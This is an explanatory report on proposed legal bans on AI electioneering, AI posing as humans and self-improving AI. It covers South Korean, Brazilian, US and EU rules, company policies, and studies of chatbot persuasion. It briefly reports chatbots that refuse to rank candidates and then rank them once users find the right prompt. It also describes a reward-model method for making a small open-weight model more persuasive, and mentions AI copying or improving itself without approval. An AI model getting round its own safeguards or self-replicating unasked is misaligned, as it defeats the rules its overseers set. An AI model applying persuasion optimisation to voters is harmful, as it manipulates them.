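# Legal bans to contain powerful AI: electioneering, counterfeit people and self-improvement

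## What are the three bans, and what do they have in common?

Since 2023, researchers, company founders and legislators have proposed legal bans to keep powerful artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. Three of these proposals would prohibit the use of AI in political campaigns, AI systems that pass as human beings, and AI that builds better AI. They come from different people, and a government could adopt any one without the others. The ban on self-improving AI mainly concerns the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A campaign chatbot or an invented person can run on a much cheaper model.

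AI electioneering is the use of AI to campaign for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A ban would prohibit a campaign from using a chatbot to talk privately with fifty thousand undecided voters, tailoring each conversation to the voter's worries to steer them all toward one candidate. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and later chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed such a ban in 2023.

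The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "counterfeit person" for an AI system that passes as a human being to someone who does not know otherwise. He and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both wanted laws against counterfeit people. Such a law would stop a company from filling a dating site with software that poses as members and writes, sends photographs and talks on the phone for weeks. A counterfeit person need not resemble anyone who exists, so the term is broader than "deepfake", which means realistic AI-made audio, images or video of a real person doing or saying something they did not.

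Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. A ban would stop a laboratory from having a model design, train and test its own successor, and then letting that successor start on the next one with no researcher approving the steps. AI R&D automation is a broader term for any use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce new AI models, even if the automation is partial or not recursive. For example, a programmer who has a model write one piece of training code has automated a little AI research. Much of the difficulty in drafting a ban on self-improvement is forbidding the recursive process while still allowing that kind of help.

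### Containment

Containment is Suleyman's term for technical, social and legal mechanisms that together keep a technology under human control. It is the central idea of *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2023) argues that without containment, discussing a technology's benefits or ethics hardly matters. For rogue malware or pathogens, containment might mean complete isolation. Otherwise, he means guardrails at several levels, strong enough in theory to stop a runaway catastrophe but not so invasive that they lead to a dystopia.

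The book ends with a ten-part agenda, which starts inside the laboratories and works outward:

1. Technical safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audits that let outsiders check whether safety measures work.
3. Choke points, above all in the supply of advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
4. Critics who help to build the technology instead of only writing about it.
5. Companies with a purpose beyond profit.
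6. Governments that build technology themselves, set standards and license the most capable systems.
7. International treaties.
8. A research culture in which people admit failures and share what they learn from them.
9. A public movement that demands controls.
10. Coherence, so that the other nine reinforce one another.

A legal ban belongs under the sixth item, and one meant to bind foreign rivals also needs the seventh. Suleyman writes, "Regulation is essential. But regulation alone is not enough." Law does not stop accidents or determined criminals, replace the money developers stand to make, or address countries' strategic reasons to compete. He sees governments as torn between restraining the technology and owning it.

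Suleyman has not been entirely consistent about precedents. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview from the week the book came out, he cited aircraft as a technology that strict licensing had contained. In the book he says people usually point to cars, planes and medicines for comparison, and he answers that it is not that simple. I think both can be true, since few companies can build an airliner but almost anyone can copy software.

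*AI's Wave*, a 2024 review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in Issues in Science and Technology, called many of the agenda's proposals naive. They argued that an international safety programme would be more like ending poverty than landing on the moon, which was hard but had a clear end point. They also doubted that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world. That doubt applies most strongly to a ban on self-improvement, because the work would happen inside laboratories, some of them abroad.

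### Four of Suleyman's questions

Suleyman offers nine questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain. Does it have many uses or one? Is it moving from physical things toward software? How fast are its price and complexity falling? Do safe alternatives exist? Can a small actor use it to do outsized damage? Can it learn or run without human oversight? Does it give a country a large strategic advantage? Does it favour attack or defence? Do scarce materials, machines or skills hold it back? Four of these questions (on uses, price, alternatives and strategic advantage) also help to show where each ban would be strong or weak, although he wrote them for technologies rather than laws.

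All three bans are hard to apply because the technology they target has many other uses. A chatbot that canvasses voters can also do homework and answer complaints, so a ban on electioneering has to single out one use of a general tool. A synthetic voice that deceives someone on a dating site can also read a novel aloud to a blind person. A model that writes good software can usually write software for training models too, so self-improvement is less specific than it looks. Suleyman advises encouraging narrow systems over general ones, but the industry has done the opposite.

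The banned activities differ more in cost. Campaign messages and invented personalities cost very little to produce and don't require a frontier model. An open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is often enough. In September 2023, in 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman conceded that people would use open models for electioneering whatever the law or the big providers decided, and said he hoped only to make it harder and more taboo. Building a new frontier model is far more expensive. Inflection AI, the company he ran at the time, expected to have 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at work by that December, and a regulator can find a building with that many chips. That may not remain true, because in the same interview he noted that developers were getting abilities like those of GPT-3,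 a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, from models with about 2 billion.

A ban is easier to introduce when alternatives exist, which favours the ban on counterfeit people. Suleyman's example is CFCs, refrigerant gases that governments could ban partly because cheaper and safer substitutes were ready. An AI system that is identified as AI can still book a table, handle a complaint or keep a lonely person company, so honest users lose little. Campaigns could go back to human writers and canvassers. Voters who wanted a quick comparison of two candidates might lose something if the ban reached that far, and Suleyman accepted that loss to avoid harm. The alternative to self-improvement is slower research, done by people or by AI whose steps people approve. Supporters of a ban want the slower pace, but a laboratory with competitors does not.

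The bans also differ in how much strategic advantage a violator could gain, and here the order reverses. A ban on AI campaigning binds both candidates in a race, so neither falls behind by obeying it, although a foreign government that wants to meddle has no such reason to comply. Pretending to be human can be very useful to a fraudster or a propagandist, but it is hard to see a country building its power on it. Self-improvement could in principle let one country or company get far ahead of all the others. Suleyman contrasts AI with chemical weapons, which states found easier to renounce because they gained little from them. Governments would therefore have the most reason to break the ban on self-improvement, which is also the ban that could make the best use of choke points.

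### A use, a deception and a capability

The three proposals also forbid different things. A ban on electioneering restricts a use, so the same paragraph about tax policy could be lawful in a seminar but unlawful in a campaign. A ban on counterfeit people restricts a deception, and an AI may still talk with someone who knows it is a machine. A ban on self-improvement restricts a capability or a research process. A laboratory could break it without releasing a product or speaking to the public.

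The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell contributed, distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviours by AI systems, which a system must avoid even when its user has a legitimate goal. Governments would typically penalise unacceptable uses after the fact, while unacceptable behaviours may also call for design rules that apply before release. The article's examples of forbidden behaviour include impersonating a human and self-replication. They do not include electioneering, perhaps because the article favours red lines around conduct that is obviously unacceptable everywhere. Campaigning is a normal part of democracy, and the objection is only to an AI doing it.

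Impersonation can be either a use or a behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, would forbid people to direct a system to impersonate someone, and would also require developers to build systems that never claim to be human. Self-improvement is harder to classify. A model that starts copying or retraining itself unasked is exhibiting a behaviour, but if its developers told it to build a successor, it is doing what it was built for and the developers are breaking the law.

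Because of these differences, each ban needs different evidence. The case for a ban on electioneering depends on whether AI persuasion changes votes, which researchers can measure. To enforce it, a prosecutor would need the message and proof of who sent it, and penalties would mostly come after the fact. In the United States, such a ban would restrict political speech, so it would probably face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass, which requires a rule to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it.

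Under a ban on counterfeit people, the disputed facts would be whether a machine produced the words and whether the reader was told. A provenance mark, which is a watermark or signed record, could help by showing how the content was made. A personhood credential could help by proving digitally that an account belongs to a real person, and it is designed not to reveal which person.

The evidence on self-improvement is inside laboratories, in computing logs, staff instructions and tests of what a model can do. The harm that supporters fear most, a permanent loss of human control, has not happened, so the case for a ban has to rest on forecasts and early signs. As the essay on the OECD site points out, punishment after the event would be useless if the loss were irreversible, so enforcement would have to begin before any harm. The essay considers an AI system "copying or improving itself without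 human approval" easier to define than one that seeks power, because copying and self-improvement involve identifiable actions. But it concludes that developers of today's language models probably could not show that their systems will stay within such limits.

Prohibition is one of several legal tools, and it makes conduct unlawful whether or not anyone is harmed. Disclosure rules permit the conduct but require a warning. Bot disclosure laws, for example, require people to be told that they are dealing with a machine. Licensing allows the conduct only for those who get permission and meet its conditions. Monitoring lets the work continue while officials watch it. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes one such plan, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which a federal centre would track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Liability leaves people free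 to act but makes them pay for the damage they cause. In practice, these categories can overlap. A law against counterfeit people that allows any bot that identifies itself is very close to a disclosure law with heavier penalties.

### From Russell's testimony to the bills of 2026

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, was an early attempt to propose some of these rules together. Russell asked the subcommittee to support an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. He also wanted rules against showing real people in fictitious events, with an exception for good-faith satire, and he wanted regulators to remove from the market any system that copied itself or broke into other computers.

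However, he did not group the three bans together. He warned that language models could produce individualised disinformation on a huge scale and corrupt democratic processes, but he proposed labels, provenance standards and independent ratings of information sources, not a ban on campaign use. He also did not propose a ban on self-improvement. He asked for licensed providers and a register of hardware, software and possibly large training runs, and he admitted that nobody could yet "delineate the class of precursor systems" whose further development might threaten human existence.

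Suleyman's interview with 80,000 Hours came two months later, and it shows how marginal the subject still was. He said that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, had been a "seismic distraction" in policy circles. Officials heard it as speculation and stopped listening, and he advised people to talk about misuse instead. But he also named recursive self-improvement, along with autonomy, as a capability that should make developers cautious, and said he would step back from it when the time came, which he expected to be in about a decade. When the interviewer asked which commitments should become law, he listed audits of model size, limits on help with weapons, and the ban on electioneering, but not a limit on self-improvement.

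Scientists proposed limits on AI self-improvement before legislators did. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), included "Autonomous Replication or Improvement" among its proposed limits. By the autumn of 2026 the idea had reached legislatures, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw superintelligence, which is distinct from self-improvement but could result from it. Some employees of leading AI companies supported their bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti,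 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

The drafters still have to solve the problem Russell described. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent even if it only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. It also bans precursor characteristics, which are listed traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has those traits.

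## What would a ban on AI electioneering forbid?

Suleyman proposed a ban in September 2023, in versions that differ in scope. In an op-ed for Fortune, he called for a ban on "the use of AI and chatbots in electioneering", starting with the 2024 US elections. He imagined a deepfake video, released three days before a vote and too good for detection software to catch, in which a presidential candidate uses a racist slur. The campaign denies it, but swing-state voters turn to the opponent anyway. He thought plausible but exaggerated or distorted stories, and misinformation that adapts to the person it targets, were a subtler and larger problem.

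The op-ed did not define electioneering. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mustafa Suleyman said that users should not be able to ask Pi, his company's chatbot, whom it would vote for or even how two candidates differ. He accepted that voters would lose some useful information, but he immediately agreed when the interviewer suggested that some uses could return once people knew how to do them safely. His proposal is therefore closer to a moratorium than a permanent ban.

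He wanted the large providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to forbid electioneering in their terms of service so that misuse would be harder and more taboo. Campaigns would declare that their materials were human-made or risk some disapproval. A month later he described a smaller step. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Aims to Limit Chatbot Use in Voting and Elections* (2023), he said that Pi would not advocate for any candidate and that his company was discussing election limits with other startups. A ban on advocacy would still allow a chatbot to compare two candidates.

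### Five possible scopes

A legislator who wanted to ban AI electioneering would have to choose how much to include. From narrowest to widest, a ban could cover:

1. **Deepfakes of candidates**, such as a fake recording of a confession.
2. **Unlabelled AI advertising**, so that a campaign may use synthetic pictures and voices only if it says so.
3. **Chatbots that canvass voters**, even if they identify themselves as machines.
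4. **Any campaign use**, including drafting an email or sorting a list of donors.
5. **Any political answer from a general assistant**, even if no campaign is involved.

The two narrowest versions target deception. A ban on canvassing bots targets the scale of persuasion, because even honest bots could give a campaign the equivalent of thousands of tireless canvassers. Lin, in *Closing the Regulatory Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, reports that politicians already use chatbots in their campaigns and cites experiments in which chatbots changed voters' choices. A ban on any campaign use would also forbid using AI for translation and spell-checking. The widest version puts the duty on AI companies instead of campaigns, and it limits what voters can find out from AI. Suleyman's proposal in the interview was that wide. Most existing laws address only deepfakes and labelling.

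### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea has a strict but narrow ban on deepfakes in election campaigns. The National Assembly passed it on 20 December 2023 as Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act. From 90 days before an election until election day, no one may produce, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-made sounds, images or videos "that are difficult to distinguish from reality" for campaigning (English translation by the digital rights group Open Net Korea, 2025). Outside the 90 days, campaigners may use such material if they label it clearly. The maximum penalty for breaking the ban is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $34,000), according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*.

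The offence requires realism but not deceit. As quoted, the provision makes no exception for content that is labelled or made with the consent of the person shown, so a candidate who clones their own voice could break it. It does not cover text. Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for constitutional lawyers, treats the Korean law as one of several "blanket deepfake bans" in Asia. Open Net Korea challenged the provision before the Constitutional Court in October 2025.

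Enforcement has been much milder than the maximum penalties suggest. The election commission made its first complaint in May 2025, during a presidential campaign. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* lists accusations including 35 postings of images of candidates in prison uniforms and ten videos with AI-generated newsreaders. Partway through the campaign, police had not indicted anyone under the ban, according to Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election*. That December, the commission reported its first fines under the deepfake rules. Two people in a small city were fined 5 million won each, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025).

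The local elections of June 2026 brought harder cases. In May someone posted a picture of a man who seemed to resemble the candidate Cho Kuk, seen from behind as he walked through a market in a party jacket, carrying shopping bags. A rule about realism is easy to apply to a forged speech, but it is less clear how it applies to a plausible picture of someone's back. According to *Deepfakes, real votes*, a news report on that campaign, officials said that manipulated content was spreading fast, often in closed online groups, and exposing the limits of enforcement.

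### Brazil's rules for October 2026

Brazil has gone furthest. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the election rules and judges disputes under them. In 2024 the court required labels on synthetic images and sound in campaign material, and it banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate. The ban covers living, dead and fictitious people, and it applies even if the person shown has agreed (Correio Braziliense, 2026).

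In March 2026, TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added further rules, including a blackout period. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Platforms must remove violations immediately, on their own initiative or on a court's order. If manipulation would be too hard for a complainant to prove, the judge may shift the burden of proof to the defendant, who must then show how and at what stages they used AI, and that the information is true.

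The blackout covers the three days in Suleyman's story of the racist slur. A forger would ignore it, but a platform could remove a video acknowledged to be AI-generated without waiting for a dispute over labelling to be resolved. If the forger insisted that the video was real, somebody would still have to decide quickly whether it was.

Campaigns may use chatbots and avatars to talk with voters if they disclose it, but may not use them to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. TRE-MT's *Inteligência artificial e eleições de risco*, a presentation by a regional electoral court, quotes the clause in full. Using bots to boost campaign content is illegal even if the content is true, according to TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026).

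The most unusual rule, Article 28, paragraph 1-C, bars AI companies' systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even if the user asks. The systems also may not give opinions, recommend a vote or favour anyone "directly or indirectly". This rule comes closer than any of the other laws to what Suleyman wanted, though it appears to allow a neutral comparison of two candidates, which he would have forbidden. It is unclear how neutral a comparison must be to avoid favouring someone indirectly.

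In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) welcome the rule on behalf of three Brazilian civil society groups. They point out that a chatbot answers privately and tailors its answers to each user, so other people cannot easily spot errors or uneven treatment. They cite a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians already used chatbots as a source of information.

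Compliance was poor at first. AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports that in a test weeks after the rule was made, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all still ranked candidates. ChatGPT named the governor of São Paulo as one of the two "technically" best options. Lopes's *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (2026) reports that an August study by the campaign group Ekō found chatbots still suggesting candidates. Yet on 2 September a unit of the electoral court told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior". The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) contrasts that assessment with a new study of eight chatbots. They could refuse to choose a candidate and then choose one anyway if the user found the right prompt, which a regulator will miss if it asks once and accepts the refusal.

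### The Bolsonaro avatar

A case from the same campaign shows why the definition of a deepfake matters. In July 2026 an AI version of former president Jair Bolsonaro appeared at his party's convention and urged people to support his son Flávio for president. Bolsonaro was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt and could not communicate with the public. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* that the avatar was an awkward case for rules aimed at misleading content because it identified itself as a simulation. Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign argued that a clearly labelled simulation was not a deepfake. The coalition of his opponent, President Lula, said the avatar broke the rules anyway.

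On 1 September the court voted 4–3 not to punish the younger Bolsonaro. The majority treated the video as part of a private event held before his candidacy was official, not as a public advertisement (Savarese, 2026, *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*). Most of the judges also held that a deepfake must be realistic and believable (Coura, 2026, *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*), so an obvious cartoon of a candidate would fall outside the ban. Because the ban covers only electoral propaganda, the decision also means that a deepfake shown at a party convention before the official campaign begins could escape it.

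### Should an assistant answer at all?

Erikson (2026) argues in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that Brazil's rule on chatbot advice deprives voters of a useful service. Websites that match voters to parties tend to attract educated people who are already interested in politics. A chatbot can start from whatever a person knows and answer almost any question without judging them. Before the UK's local elections in May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so.

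The advice has often been bad. Erikson describes a study by the Dutch data protection authority before the 2025 parliamentary election, which found that chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and ignored the middle ground. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini in Hungary with sets of beliefs written to match each party's positions, and neither gave reliable guidance. Erikson proposes independent audits and disclosure of any advertising in the answers rather than a ban.

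These findings support a ban on recommendations better than a ban on comparisons. By Erikson's account, chatbots are somewhat reliable at stating a party's position but inconsistent at matching positions to ideologies. A voter who asks where two candidates stand on rent control is therefore asking for something chatbots do fairly well, and Suleyman's version of the ban would forbid it too. The best defence of his version is that a comparison can be slanted by what it leaves out, and a company can more easily check that its chatbot refuses to compare candidates than that its comparisons are fair.

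### The United States and the European Union

The United States has no federal ban on AI electioneering. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would forbid people to distribute "materially deceptive" AI-made audio or visual media about federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. The QUIET Act would require disclosure when automated calls use AI and would raise penalties for some impersonation by voice or text. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both bills in February 2026 as introduced but not advanced. Neither bill would stop a campaign from using AI to write to voters.

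An older law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, already restricts some AI calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the act, so a campaign generally needs a person's prior consent before using one to call their mobile phone.

Many states have their own deepfake laws, which differ in what they forbid. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty was a year in jail. As enacted, the law covered video but not a cloned voice on its own. Minnesota's 2023 law also covers sound recordings, but it applies only if the person depicted did not consent. Other states only require a label. Courts have blocked some of these laws on free speech grounds.

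The European Union relies on transparency. Its regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, requires advertisements to show who paid for them and whether they were targeted, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover. Erikson notes that major platforms went further than the regulation requires and responded by dropping political advertising in the EU altogether.

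The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but does not ban them. It classes them as high-risk, so their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. It would cover a bot built to canvass voters, but probably not a general assistant, because the assistant's provider does not intend it for that purpose. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. In the meantime, data protection law limits AI campaigning by governing how campaigns may use personal data, as Gillibrand and Ganley point out in a 2025 law article.

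### What the AI companies allow

A commercial model provider's terms may be stricter than the law for campaigns that use its model. OpenAI's policy has changed since Suleyman asked for an industry-wide refusal. In January 2024, the company barred politicians and their campaigns from using its tools and prohibited chatbots that posed as candidates, according to Fung's CNN report, *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation. It’s been tried before*.

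OpenAI's current usage policy still prohibits "political campaigning", but its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI says the restriction is meant to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI", which resembles the temporary ban Suleyman and his interviewer discussed. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes the contrast between the broad policy and the company's openness to other campaign uses.

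OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan filed with Brazil's electoral court in August, bars campaigns from using the company's products to generate emails, text messages or automated calls to voters, to decide which voter receives which message, or to run a public chatbot. It allows them to use the products for internal memos, polling summaries, slogans and speeches that a person will deliver. Roughly, the plan forbids uses in which the AI's words reach voters without a person in between. The AI Act's exemption for logistics tools follows similar reasoning.

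Under the plan, OpenAI trains its models to refuse forbidden requests, scans for violations with automated tools and can suspend accounts. But the company concedes that these measures do not remove every risk. It also leaves its API, which developers use to build their own products on its models, outside the plan's main scope. A campaign consultant who needs to make fifty thousand requests is more likely to use the API than ChatGPT.

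For the US midterms in November 2026, OpenAI accepted no political advertising. It also updated ChatGPT with information from the nonprofit Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and polling places, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

Anthropic has a similar range of prohibitions on election misuse, according to Tech Policy Press, but its approach to voters' questions is the opposite of Suleyman's. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which Anthropic published in April ahead of the midterms, says that its model, Claude, should give comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers about parties, candidates and issues, and describes the company's work to measure and prevent political bias. In Erikson's test, Claude went beyond balanced answers and suggested candidates to watch after learning very little about the user.

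Google was once the closest to Suleyman's position. Before the 2024 elections, it restricted which election questions its chatbot would answer. But by the spring of 2026, Gemini was ranking Brazilian candidates in AFP's test and giving Hungarians voting advice in Liberties' test, so any remaining restrictions did not amount to a general refusal. Since late 2023, Google's advertising rules have also required election advertisements with realistic synthetic content to carry a disclosure.

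### One campaign, five acts

Suppose that two weeks before an election, a campaign clones an opponent's voice to make a fake recording. It also clones its own candidate's voice to deliver a translated speech, drafts emails to voters with AI, and has a chatbot phone voters. A voter also asks an AI assistant whom to vote for. The table shows how the election rules above, and a few general ones, would apply.

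| Act | South Korea | Brazil | United States | European Union | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of opponent's voice | Banned if realistic | Banned if realistic | No federal election ban; some states ban it | Needs a deepfake label | Banned |
| Own candidate's speech, translated with a cloned voice | Banned if realistic | Banned if realistic, even with consent | Mostly allowed | Needs a deepfake label | Translation allowed; mass campaign messaging banned |
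| AI-drafted emails | Not covered | No label needed for plain text | Allowed | Allowed; sponsor label if it is an advertisement | Banned for messages to voters |
| Chatbot that calls voters | Probably banned if the voice sounds real | Banned as telemarketing | Usually needs consent for mobile phones | Must disclose that it is AI; high-risk duties to follow | Banned |
| Voter asks whom to choose | Not covered | Assistant may not recommend anyone | Allowed | Allowed | Facts allowed; ChatGPT should not take sides |

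Suleyman's ban would forbid all five. Existing rules are most consistent on faking an opponent's voice, although an American campaign that did this might escape punishment in a state with no deepfake law.

The translated speech is the strangest result. South Korea and Brazil forbid it because their bans depend on how real the voice sounds, even though the candidate said those words and the translation lets listeners understand them. American laws mostly forbid deception, and the EU requires only a label. Suleyman would side with the stricter countries. His op-ed lists, among its early warning signs, an Indian politician who appeared to speak several local dialects.

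Many of the limits on chatbots that phone voters come from older laws. Brazil's electoral rules already prohibited campaign telemarketing at any hour, whether the caller was a person or a machine, and the American consent rule dates from 1991. A campaign could avoid both by moving the same conversation to a text chat on its own website. It would still have to disclose the bot in Brazil, but no federal election rule would apply in the United States.

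The emails show the limits of relying on companies. OpenAI's rules are the only ones in the table that forbid them outright, and they bind only OpenAI's customers. A campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can write a different email to every voter in the district, and most of these places don't require it to tell anyone.

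## How far can AI sway voters?

The case for banning AI electioneering is strongest if AI can change how people vote. In experiments, discussing politics with a chatbot changes people's political opinions. But most of the change fades, and people seldom have such conversations outside paid studies.

### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average across versions of the test, they moved 9.4 points further toward the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive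 conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

These points are not votes. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 on the scale has moved ten points and still disagrees.

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that each argued for one of two leading candidates. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before national elections in 2025. On a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other, Americans who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Kamala Harris than those who talked with a pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland the gap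 was about 10 points. Each gap combines the effects of two opposed chatbots, so the effect of either one alone is smaller. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times as far as advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020 did. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump.

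The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Harris's share rose by 2.1 percentage points among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and up to 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. The effect was larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, voting intentions differed by 22.7 points between those who talked to a chatbot arguing for it and those who talked to one arguing against it. The sample is small, but it makes sense that people are easier to persuade about a question they have hardly considered than about a candidate as familiar as Donald Trump.

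Tests of newer models have found similar or larger effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. A short video by a human advocate raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because a 30-to-60-second video takes much less of a voter's attention than a seven-turn conversation.

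Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by having both people and AI persuade through text chat. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional canvassers, whose work a campaign bot would replace, by 5.9 points, although canvassers don't usually work by typing to strangers.

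### How long it lasts

About a third of the American effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). In the large UK study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. For the contest with debaters, the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them re-rated their opinions a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

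This means a campaign could gain as much from one conversation in the last week before the vote as from several in the summer. It also suggests that a temporary ban before an election, like the 90-day one in South Korea's deepfake law, would prevent much of the effect.

### Why chatbots persuade

Hackenburg and his co-authors tested eight styles of argument in the UK study, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction was to give lots of facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

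The contest with debaters supports the same conclusion. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human's writing speed and length, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. But an AI that only matches elite debaters could still hold thousands of such conversations at once.

Lin and colleagues found that telling the chatbots not to use facts cut the gap between opposing bots from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues are less sure that facts are the cause. In their second experiment, telling models to use information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. They also object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally. I think the safest reading is that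 making many relevant arguments helps, but no single instruction gets every model to do it.

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. In the UK study, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training specifically for persuasion could have a larger effect. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A campaign with modest resources could do the same with an open-weight model, without being bound by a commercial provider's terms of service.

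### Does it help to know the voter?

Suleyman worried about misinformation that adapts to the person it targets. The best-known evidence for this fear comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people each had a short online debate with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time.

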